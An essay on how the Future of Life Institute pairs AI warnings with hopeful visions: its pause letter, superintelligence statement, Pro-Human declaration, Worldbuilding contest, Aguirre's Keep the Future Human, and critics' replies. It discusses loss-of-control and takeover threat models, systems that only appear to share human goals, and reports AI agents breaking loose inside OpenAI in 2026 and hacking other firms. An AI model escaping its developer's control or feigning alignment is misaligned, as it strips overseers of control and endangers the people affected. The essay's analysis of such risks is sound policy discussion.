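# How the Future of Life Institute combines warnings about AI with hopeful visions of the future

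## The institute and its three public appeals, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US-based nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on extreme risks from technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence. It is best known for public letters warning about AI, but it also runs contests, essays and campaigns that describe a good future with AI. Its stated purpose covers both. FLI's *Our mission* commits the institute to steering technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". An older wording, still found in Partnership on AI's member profile *Future of Life Institute*, emphasized hope more, giving FLI's aim as "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future".

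Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI): the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who ran the institute at first, according to FLI's *About us*. A $10 million gift from Elon Musk started its research grants in 2015. It now employs more than 35 people full time. Tegmark, a professor at MIT, was president and Aguirre was executive director when FLI issued its pause letter in 2023 and its superintelligence statement in 2025. By March 2026 Aguirre was president and CEO. He told the podcast network TWiT that the founders had wanted to nudge AI and other technologies "from the more risky to the more positive side".

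### AGI, superintelligence and Tool AI

FLI's appeals depend on a distinction between kinds of AI that *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out most fully. Aguirre finds "human-level AI", a common gloss of artificial general intelligence (AGI), too vague, since humans differ enormously in ability and AI already beats all of them at some tasks while failing at others. He defines AGI as a system that combines three properties: autonomy (it acts without supervision), generality (it handles many kinds of task and learns new ones) and intelligence (it does them well). A chess program is intelligent but narrow, while a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but has little autonomy. Full AGI would do essentially all human cognitive work without help, at or above the level of top experts. No single person meets that standard, and Aguirre suggests imagining the ten most capable people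 one knows of combined into one.

Superintelligence goes beyond this. In its 2025 statement, FLI describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Aguirre sets a somewhat higher threshold in his table, requiring AI to outperform humanity's collective expertise, and he treats all these grades as points on a continuum.

FLI calls the alternative "Tool AI", meaning powerful AI that stays under human control and serves human purposes. In Aguirre's scheme, a tool can be very capable or very general as long as it does not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and its engineers make it as controllable as its power requires. His examples are advanced coding assistants, research tools and data-analysis platforms. The distinction lets FLI oppose one line of AI development and promote another without contradicting itself.

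### The pause letter

FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public language model. The letter opens by warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" and describing a race among laboratories to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control. Four questions follow: whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda; automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones; develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"; and risk losing control of our civilisation.

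The questions progress from a harm already visible in 2023 to one that no system of the time could have caused. A single footnote covers the same range, citing both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the harms of existing language models, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. FLI does not answer the questions, and insists only that "unelected tech leaders" must not be the ones to answer them.

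The central demand is that all AI laboratories immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and cover every key actor. If the laboratories do not agree to it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts should write shared safety protocols that make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also lists measures for governments and developers to work on in parallel: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarking of synthetic content, auditing, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to handle economic and political disruption. FLI said explicitly that it did not want to stop AI development in general.

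In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), FLI acknowledged that the measures would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months, and wrote that the pause could help channel political will towards them. It also proposed making "more powerful than GPT-4" measurable by setting a threshold on the total computation used in a training run.

The letter closes with the promise that "humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI." It describes an "AI summer" in which people reap the rewards of existing systems and society gets time to adapt. The phrase plays on "winters," AI researchers' term for past slumps in their field, and the letter contrasts this summer with rushing "unprepared into a fall." The public is supposed to lose little from a pause because these benefits do not depend on the next, larger system. FLI cites human cloning and other technologies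 on which society has held back as precedents. The FAQ adds the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted risky experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them, after which biotechnology advanced rapidly.

FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. FLI's May 2023 PDF of the letter lists Bengio, Russell, Musk, Steve Wozniak of Apple, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu among its prominent signatories. The list includes a few DeepMind researchers but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies best placed to carry out its proposals.

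The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the public heard of it a week later. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* (2023) gives 29 March as the day Bengio signed. FLI had circulated the text under embargo, but someone shared it early on social media, and pranksters then added false names. The text therefore probably dates from 22 March and its general release from 29 March. FLI uses the earlier date. The letter had 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023 and 31,810 in August 2026, so most people signed in the first weeks.

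No laboratory paused. The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that the letter had "failed to secure a hiatus", and that Tegmark had not expected it to stop the companies, which he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom". Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, found that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) said that the organisers had failed to get a pause, but that the letter had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI. By then FLI itself was calling for regulation, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023).

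### The superintelligence statement

Two and a half years later, FLI published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which consists of a one-sentence demand and a four-sentence note on its context. Here the promise comes first: "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity." FLI then warns that many leading companies are also pursuing superintelligence, which raises concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and "even potential human extinction". Neither the body of the pause letter nor FLI's 2026 declaration mentions extinction. FLI's stated aim is to create "common knowledge" of opposition to a rush toward superintelligence, so that critics learn how many others share their view and know that the others know it too.

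The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". It does not specify who would impose the prohibition, what share of scientists makes a consensus, or how to measure buy-in.

This brevity helped FLI gather an unusually mixed group. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI scientists; five Nobel laureates; Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice; Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon; a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; evangelical leaders; an adviser to the Pope on AI; and Prince Harry and Meghan.

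The signatories' comments in the release show that they understood the proposal differently. Bengio writes of what must happen "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he treats the prohibition as a step towards that goal. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue superintelligence and calls it "a frontier too far". Russell describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. The release also defines superintelligence slightly more loosely than the statement does, as outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks rather than "essentially all". A prohibition based on the looser definition would begin to apply earlier.

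Sources differ on the statement's date and number of signatures. FLI released it on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatories, as The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported that day. The press release begins "Today" but now carries the date 27 March 2026, and FLI's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, dates the statement to 22 September 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gave more than 50,000 signatures in late 2025. The statement's own site showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI's overview page showed 134,015 in October 2026, but FLI's page on its cause areas had already shown the same number in April, three months before the lower figure. Neither site explains the gap. The July figure is safer to quote because it comes from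 the site that collects the signatures, and the origin of at least part of it is stated.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) uses the contrast between fear and hope to frame its whole text. According to the preamble, humanity "faces a fork in the road". One path is a "race to replace", in which machines replace people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions, while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. On the other path, "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" empower people, strengthen families and communities, and help create "unprecedented health and prosperity", a phrase taken from the superintelligence statement.

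Thirty-three principles follow under five headings. Several concern control of advanced systems. These systems must have an off-switch, and nobody may design them to replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. This group includes the prohibition on superintelligence. Many of the rest deal with products already on sale. Companies should test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, label AI content that people could mistake for human work, and not profit from children's emotional attachment. Others would bar monopolies, bailouts and legal personhood for AI, and would create criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

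This breadth comes partly from how FLI produced the text. Hardin (2026) reports in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition wrote the declaration over several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, whereas most signatories of the pause letter had received a finished document. FLI's PDF of the declaration is dated 26–28 January 2026, the dates of the New Orleans meeting. The public launch was on 4 March, although FLI's list of open letters gives the date as 24 March.

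The supporting organisations include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Rice, Bengio, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed as individuals, as did Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. The signatories did not necessarily agree to all 33 demands, since in the PDF they endorse only "the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute added a note that some provisions on liability and competition still need working out. The number of organisations listed is a poor measure of support, because the list mixes national unions with very small firms and includes several names twice.

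### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI called for longer halts over time. In 2023 it wanted a pause of at least six months. *Our Position on AI* (May 2024) still supported a pause on frontier training runs and added a moratorium on superintelligence. The moratorium would last at least 15 years, and beyond that until developers could give safety guarantees and the world had deliberated and consented. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition with no fixed term. The 2026 declaration keeps that open-ended prohibition with one small change of wording: it requires a scientific consensus that superintelligence "can be done" safely, rather than that it "will be done" safely. The new condition is weaker, though nothing suggests that FLI meant it as a concession.

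The demand also became narrower. A pause on everything above GPT-4 would have stopped the next big training run at a handful of companies. The prohibition in the statement leaves a company free to train larger models so long as it is not developing superintelligence. But it places a heavier burden of proof on opponents of the restriction. A six-month pause lapses unless someone renews it, while the prohibition stands until its opponents can show consensus and consent. The pause letter already included the idea that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence in their effects, and by 2025 FLI had made it the central demand. Aguirre would go further than the statement and close the "gates" to full AGI as well, although he allows that humanity might one day deliberately choose to open them.

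### How much danger, how much benefit

A word count gives a rough idea of the mix of danger, benefit and demand in each appeal. The figures below count all the words in a sentence under its main point. Demand covers sentences that say what someone should do, and any that introduce or support a demand. The count includes the running text and the statement's context note, but not titles, headings, the names of the principles, footnotes or notices. A hyphenated compound counts as one word.

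| Appeal | Danger | Benefit | Demands | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | 130 (22%) | 56 (9%) | 404 (68%) | 590 |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | 57 (48%) | 9 (8%) | 54 (45%) | 120 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) | 74 (10%) | 38 (5%) | 645 (83%) | 773 |

The declaration's total includes 16 words, its sentence about the fork in the road, that fit none of the three groups.

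All three appeals give more words to danger than to benefit, by about two to one in the pause letter and the declaration and by six to one in the statement. Some of the sorting is debatable. I counted the statement's sentence about the companies' goal as danger, but it could be read as plain description, and without it the ratio falls to three to one. The declaration's low share for danger is partly an artefact of the sorting, because many principles name a harm while forbidding it. I would therefore not rely on the percentages, but no reasonable re-sorting puts benefit ahead.

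The descriptions of the benefits are also vague. The three texts contain a total of 103 words about them, which name no disease, invention or date. FLI's press release for the statement is only slightly more specific, mentioning tools for health, energy and education. The institute has relied on other formats to present detailed pictures of the future it wants.

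## The futures the institute offers, and why it offers them

FLI's most detailed pictures of a good future come from a contest it opened in January 2022, more than a year before the pause letter, and from *Keep the Future Human*, the long essay Aguirre published in March 2025. AI helps bring about the good future in both, but the contest required that future to include AGI, while in the essay it depends on nobody building AGI, at least for now.

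### Why FLI wants hopeful futures

When the Future of Life Institute announced the contest on the effective altruism movement's online forum, staff wrote that reducing the risk of catastrophe was "only half of the organisation's mission", although people tend to think of it as an "existential risk organisation". The other half was to promote technologies that benefit all life on Earth, and the contest grew largely out of that aim.

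FLI offers hopeful futures partly to give society something to aim for. In FLI's podcast *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre compared society to a parent. Parents protect their children by imagining everything that could hurt them, but a parent who imagines only harm overlooks the child's opportunities and never weighs risks against benefits. Aguirre thought that society had lately let technology and markets carry it along, and he wanted people to choose some goals for about two decades ahead. He did not expect the world to reach any of them, but he thought it would get closer with a goal than without one. His colleague Yelizarova added that a good future is harder to imagine than a disaster, because a detailed picture of a good future needs answers to today's most pressing problems.

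FLI also meant the exercise to be a source of policy ideas. It hoped that entrants' accounts of how their worlds had avoided an arms race, or kept AGI under control, would point to measures it could investigate and then advocate. Several of its policy initiatives had already come out of a worldbuilding event in 2019.

FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* describes media depictions of the future as "overwhelmingly dystopian", and FLI intended the contest to challenge that. FLI gives no count to support the description, but it is easy to believe.

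The announcement also contains FLI's most direct explanation of why it combines warnings with hope. Staff worried that a very vivid picture of a risk makes people react to the possibility of a bad outcome, ignore its probability, and perhaps come to oppose the technology altogether. Telling them that much can be done to reduce the danger does not solve this, because only a worthwhile benefit gives them a reason to accept any danger. FLI found such benefits hard to describe because few people had worked out what a good future with AGI might contain, so it hoped to borrow material from the winning entries.

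### The Worldbuilding contest

Worldbuilding means creating a detailed and consistent imagined world, as novelists and film studios do. FLI asked for plausible worlds that people would want to live in, and it set some of the facts in advance. The year is 2045. AGI has existed for at least five years, and AI is transforming one sector after another. The United States, the European Union and China maintain an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There has been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looks bright.

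Each entry had four parts: a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with two events and one statistic for every year, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to 14 prompts, and a piece of art, music or video. The prompts made it hard to be vaguely optimistic, because entrants had to explain how their world kept AGI safe, whether one AI system dominated the others, what had happened to global inequality, and how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% could expect to live.

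FLI counted 144 teams from 44 countries, a total of 352 people, and chose 20 finalists. First prize was $20,000, followed by two second prizes of $10,000 each, five third prizes of $2,000, ten fourth prizes of $1,000 and up to five discretionary prizes of up to $2,000. These add up to at most $70,000, although FLI advertised a purse of $100,000. Prizes grew with team size, so that a team of five received double, which presumably explains the difference.

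Some readers of the announcement thought the premises contradicted each other. One commenter expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a couple of years and completely transform the world, and therefore thought no story that obeyed the rules could be plausible. Another objected that even a slow takeoff would upset the balance between the great powers. An organiser replied that FLI wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting", and that it had changed one thing about the world and kept the rest familiar so that entrants could concentrate on AI. The organiser did not claim that this was the most likely course. On the podcast, Aguirre also conceded "a little bit of tension" between the power of AGI and a world that still resembled the present one, and entrants had to resolve it.

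### What the winners imagined

The winner was Mako Yass, a programmer from Auckland who calls himself a "stray philosopher-designer." He told FLI that he entered mainly because people disputing the rules were calling the task impossible and he saw holes in their argument.

In his world, *To Light*, an AI has designed Brightmoss, a living medicine that stays in the body, cures most diseases and greatly extends life. Drones shaped like doves deliver it for free. Tempering, which is roughly mind uploading, lets anyone live indefinitely with greater intelligence. Every human holds an equal share of humanity's future resources, and some people have moved to enormous structures around the sun. The main remaining problem is that a few people refuse the treatment and die.

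This world comes about because of a scare. Yass imagines tests that read an AI system's expectations directly from its internal workings, so that it cannot lie. Researchers use such a test on a new system and find that it expects humans to go extinct within 50 years of its release. Out of fear, countries form a global alliance, which then builds a safe AGI. Yass's hopeful future depends on a warning that everyone believes, and he admitted that humanity probably could not build such an alliance yet.

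A seven-person team from two research centres at Cambridge University shared second place. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) calls their world "Meraki", while FLI's podcast calls it "Core Central". A single AGI runs on a supercomputer beneath Antarctica and directs a hierarchy of lesser systems, which administer continents, regions and services such as health and education. People rarely notice these systems and deal instead with "Avatars", sociable embodied AIs that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. A United Nations agency created by an AI employs humans and Avatars to ensure that the central system accounts for the values of different cultures. By the end of the timeline, countries are about to vote on merging into one state. John Burden, one of the team, told FLI that so much centralisation could help with problems like climate change and nuclear war but could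 also enable totalitarianism.

*Hall of Mirrors*, which won a third prize, is much darker. Only one AGI exists, and its developer keeps it in quarantine because the world would end if the AGI affected it more than slightly. Narrower AI does nearly everything else. It could replace all white-collar workers, but most of them keep their jobs and spend their days on office politics. People live in separate media bubbles and cannot agree on what is real. Still, medicine is better, travel is cheap and suicide is rarer.

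Its main creator was Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early research group on the dangers of advanced AI (FLI, *Imagine A World*, 2023). The contest required both AGI by 2040 and a good outcome. Vassar told FLI that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as in his story and for people to handle it well enough to have "more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival". FLI opened the episode with this remark, but Vassar's best guess was that humanity would survive, because he expected AGI to come much more slowly than in his story. He also described his world as close to a best case, and thought its social system was more than 70% likely to collapse before reaching the state he depicted.

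One prizewinner's doubts suggest that a vivid and consistent story is weak evidence that its ending is likely, even to the person who wrote it, though they don't show that the other worlds are implausible. FLI said from the start that worldbuilding is not prediction, and it told listeners not to take the ideas in the series as its own positions.

The other finalists' entries varied widely. Jackson Wagner, himself a finalist, summarized them in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. In his own entry, governments use prediction markets and new forms of voting to make wiser decisions, until they are competent enough to coordinate on AI safety. A Kenyan team replaced today's countries with "digital nations", and another team imagined governments chosen by lot and AI that lets people talk to animals.

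FLI then tried to bring such futures to a larger audience. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported that it joined Hollywood, Health & Society and the Writers Guild of America East in a contest for television pilots set in a future that most people would like to live in. In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, FLI began *Imagine A World* (2023), a series of interviews with the creators of eight of the worlds.

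### *Keep the Future Human*

The title of Aguirre's essay changed over several versions. The February 2024 preprint was called *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, with a subtitle about choosing not to develop "superhuman general-purpose artificial intelligence". The March 2025 version is called *Keep the Future Human*, so the main title now names something to preserve. The gates have moved to the subtitle, which also promises to explain "What We Should Build Instead". But Aguirre had already promised in 2024 that humanity could have "nearly all of the benefits we really want" from AI with the gates closed.

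Aguirre's argument starts from the three properties in his definition of AGI: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with all three can take over a whole job, including the decisions, while a system that lacks one still leaves people something to do. Aguirre writes that a system with all three would also have advantages over a human competitor. It would not tire, it would run faster on more hardware, and its owner could copy it along with everything it has learned. It could also improve itself more quickly than any person can.

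He does not expect its makers to control it reliably. Ordinary software can produce surprising results, but it rarely does a kind of thing nobody programmed it to do. General AI can, because training gives it abilities its developers neither intended nor foresaw. Developers can reward good behaviour, but it is much harder to tell whether a system cares about what people want or only acts as if it does. More autonomy makes both problems worse, because a less supervised system tends to be less predictable and more driven by its own goals.

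The "gates" are the thresholds to AGI and superintelligence, and Aguirre proposes four measures to keep them closed.

The first is compute accounting. Developers would use a common standard to measure and report how much computation they use to train and run their models. Aguirre chose computation because it can be counted and because more of it has reliably produced more capable systems.

Caps on computation would rest on those accounts. The essay's example sets them at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. Aguirre estimated that leading models at the time took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the cap would have allowed training runs 10 to 100 times larger. The limit on running speed is about the speed he thinks OpenAI's reasoning model o3 needed to solve abstract puzzles as fast as a competent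 person. Law and security features built into the chips would back the caps.

Anyone who develops a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would be strictly liable for the harm it does, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. Developers of systems that lack at least one of the three properties could qualify for milder rules, which gives companies a financial reason to build tools.

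Under tiered regulation, a system would face more requirements the more of those three properties it is strong in. Weak or narrow systems would face few or none. A system strong in all three would need official approval in advance, and anything above the caps would be forbidden unless countries agreed to raise them.

*Engineering the future*, the ninth of the essay's ten chapters, discusses what to build in place of AGI. Within Tool AI, Aguirre wants much more care over systems with two of the three properties than over those with only one, such as a bot that bids in auctions. He says people must make the important decisions, and any system that acts on its own must come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. It is unclear whether anyone can provide such guarantees, and he calls the programme very ambitious.

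His main example of the benefits is medicine. He would give biologists, chemists and medical researchers powerful tools, and he sees no need for "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses" when millions of human researchers could do more with AI's help. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so narrow systems like it fit easily under the caps.

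He suggests that governments pursue an "Apollo project" in place of a race to AGI. It would pay for secure chips, mathematical proofs that an AI system has features such as an off-switch, the rewriting of vulnerable software, and AI-assisted science. Individuals would get AI assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to the user rather than to the company that supplies them. A resident or official could "talk to a city" through an AI system that gathers the views and needs of millions of inhabitants and answers questions about them. Other systems would trace where information came from or mediate disputes.

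Aguirre acknowledges that curing all diseases and achieving immortality will take longer without AGI, and he calls this "a real cost". He accepts the delay because society can still gain these benefits later, whereas it may lose everything if it rushes. He also expects Tool AI to cause serious problems, including large job losses over a period of years, better scams, and content designed to be addictive to one particular person. The job losses will probably require some form of basic income. He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can remove their safeguards. His answer to whether society can manage all this is "a clear...maybe".

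This future is less enchanting but more believable than the ones most of the contest winners described. It has no characters and no date, and much of it consists of institutions that someone would have to design and pay for. Aguirre ends instead with *The choice before us*, a chapter that opens with the other human species that shared ice-age Europe with our ancestors and died out, wholly or partly because of them.

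### From a future with AGI to one without it

Aguirre helped present the contest and then wrote the essay, but the two projects treat AGI differently. The 2022 contest required every hopeful world to include AGI as its one major novelty, while in the 2025 essay's hopeful world, people have declined to build it.

The judgment of AGI changed, while the definition stayed much the same. On the 2022 podcast, Yelizarova defined AGI as AI at least as good as a human in every task, which is close to the essay's "full AGI". In 2022 Aguirre said that machines would be able to do most intellectual work, and he connected this with soaring productivity and a wave of inventions. The essay treats the same capacity to replace people as a reason not to build full AGI. The attitude to public opposition also changed. The contest announcement treated opposition to a technology as an unwelcome side effect of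 vivid warnings, whereas the 2025 superintelligence statement was meant to make opposition visible.

FLI was still broadcasting interviews about good futures with AGI in October 2023, and by February 2024 Aguirre was writing that humanity should not build superhuman general AI: "Not now, perhaps not ever." Strictly speaking, the positions are compatible. The contest asked people to suppose that AGI had arrived safely, which is not the same as recommending it, and Aguirre's essay allows for AGI one day if people can make it safe and choose to have it. A world like *To Light* could still come about on his terms, but later. Of the three winners described above, *Hall of Mirrors* comes closest to the world he now recommends because it has a single quarantined AGI and relies on lesser systems, though he would be unlikely to want its politics.

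Neither FLI's contest materials nor Aguirre's *Engineering the future* explains the change. Aguirre does support his later view with reasons for not building AGI, including a 2024 estimate that superhuman systems might be only a few years away. But neither those reasons nor the dates alone explain why FLI had earlier asked the public to imagine a good world with AGI. *Worldbuilding competition* still invites readers to explore futures with "strong artificial intelligence" and lists the superintelligence statement among FLI's "other projects in this area", without commenting on the difference.

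## Objections to the warning, the demand and the hope

Within days, some researchers criticized the pause letter for warning of imaginary dangers, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, criticized it for making a real danger look manageable. Some critics of FLI's hopeful vision doubt that Tool AI can remain a tool, and others think the best future is the one FLI wants to prohibit.

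### Present harms and imagined minds

The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, but the paper's four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. In DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they argue that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy automated systems. On this view, a warning about future digital minds puts the blame in the wrong place. They close by accusing the companies of exploitative practices and of "rapidly centralizing power", in a passage reproduced in *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023). They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers.

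They did agree with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* (2023). In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

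In their statement, the four also attacked FLI's hopes. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they call FLI "longtermist", meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future, and link it with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonize space and create trillions of digital people. *To Light*, the winner of FLI's contest, comes fairly close to this vision, with mind uploading and settlements around the sun. Aguirre's 2025 essay, which describes loyal assistants and better medical research, does not, so the charge fits the FLI of 2022 better than its present campaign.

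Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote AI Snake Oil, a newsletter about exaggerated claims for AI, argued in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023) that each of the letter's questions replaced a present problem with a speculative one. On floods of machine-made propaganda, they argued that spreading propaganda is harder than writing it, and that the actual trouble was people trusting unreliable output. The news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles that it drafted with an automated tool. On the end of all jobs, they argued that companies were already using artists' work without payment, and that workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. On losing control of civilization, they pointed out that attackers could already make chatbots leak confidential information.

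They also thought the letter helped the companies it criticized. It repeated OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 uncritically and so advertised the product, which they called "criti-hype". It also gave companies a respectable reason to keep their models secret. They did not expect a pause to contain language models, which were cheap and getting cheaper, and a compressed one already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred regulation of particular applications through product safety and consumer protection law.

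FLI's FAQ answered both charges. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, FLI wrote "Absolutely not". It listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power among those harms, and named measures against them that it had supported, including the EU AI Act. On hype, FLI admitted that it might be wrong about how soon AGI would come, but thought the consequences of being right were too serious to ignore. The 2026 declaration is a better answer than either of these, because many of its principles deal with products already on sale. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

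Events have weakened the charge that loss of control is science fiction. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Narayanan and Kapoor had foreseen AI assistants taking harmful actions in the real world, but they expected an outside attacker to cause them. No outside attacker was behind these incidents. They fall far short of machines replacing humanity, but they involved a developer losing control of its own system.

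Bender's position has not changed. In May 2026 she described the companies' alarming statements as "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). But it is hard to call the claims about the hacking unsubstantiated, whatever the companies' motives.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. If so, FLI's fears and its more extravagant hopes rest on the same mistake. By November 2026 they accepted that AI is transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say that people and organizations will set the pace of social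 change more than the technology will. They find it surprising that some of the industry's strongest critics share its executives' belief in all-powerful AI and therefore focus on slowing AI down. Kapoor and his colleagues would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient.

This disagreement is narrower than the one in 2023, because it concerns the remedy more than whether the danger exists. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing the pace "can buy valuable time". FLI could adopt most of their programme, and Aguirre's proposal to rewrite vulnerable software already fits it. FLI's best reply to the rest is that resilience helps a society recover from damage, but no society could recover after permanently losing control to a superintelligence.

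### A pause against extinction

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, explained in TIME in March 2023 why he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. He thought that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but that the letter was "asking for too little" to solve the problem.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI smarter than people would do what humans want only if its makers gave it the right goals, which nobody knows how to do. If they got the goals wrong, the system would have no reason to spare anyone, and humanity would lose to it as surely as a child loses to a chess program. In most fields engineers learn from their failures, but he argued that here the first serious failure would kill everyone, so the first attempt has to work. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its abilities of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take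 half as long, so a six-month pause would make no real difference. He also worried that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing.

He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and limit training computation, lowering the limit as algorithms improve. He said they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, and he later added that he had meant conventional ones. He thought an honest advocate of a treaty had to admit that it would be backed by force.

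FLI never presented six months as enough, and mainly hoped that competing companies would use the time to coordinate. This does not answer Yudkowsky's objection, because he believed that a modest request would lead people to underestimate the problem. Ordinary people hearing about the danger for the first time had told his friends that maybe nobody should build AGI, and he thought they deserved to hear how bad the situation was.

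The 2025 superintelligence statement moved much of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. It mentions extinction, and its prohibition has no end date. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, signed it. In his note of support, reproduced in *Regardless of X, you can still just sign* (2025), he calls the race to superintelligence "suicidal" but rejects scientific consensus as a sufficient test, because a consensus of alchemists in 1100 would not have made a potion of immortality work. Another signatory hesitated because the wording seemed to allow superhuman AI once some scientists and enough of the public approved.

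Other parts of the complaint remain, because the statement contains no means of enforcement and still allows large training runs. A prohibition that starts at the line may also come too late if a laboratory can cross it without noticing. Yudkowsky's standard is very strict, however. In The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* (2025), he calls anything short of an effective international treaty that shuts AI down "a sad little consolation prize".

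Stronger demands also have drawbacks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), regrets having welcomed the pause letter, although he did not sign it. He writes that opponents have used it for years "as a club" against anyone who says advanced AI might be dangerous, as if every such person wanted an immediate pause. The 2025 superintelligence statement, which demanded more, also lost some earlier allies. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. Tegmark, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), reports that he offered the superintelligence statement to the chief executives of every leading US AI company, and none signed.

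### Whether a tool can stay a tool

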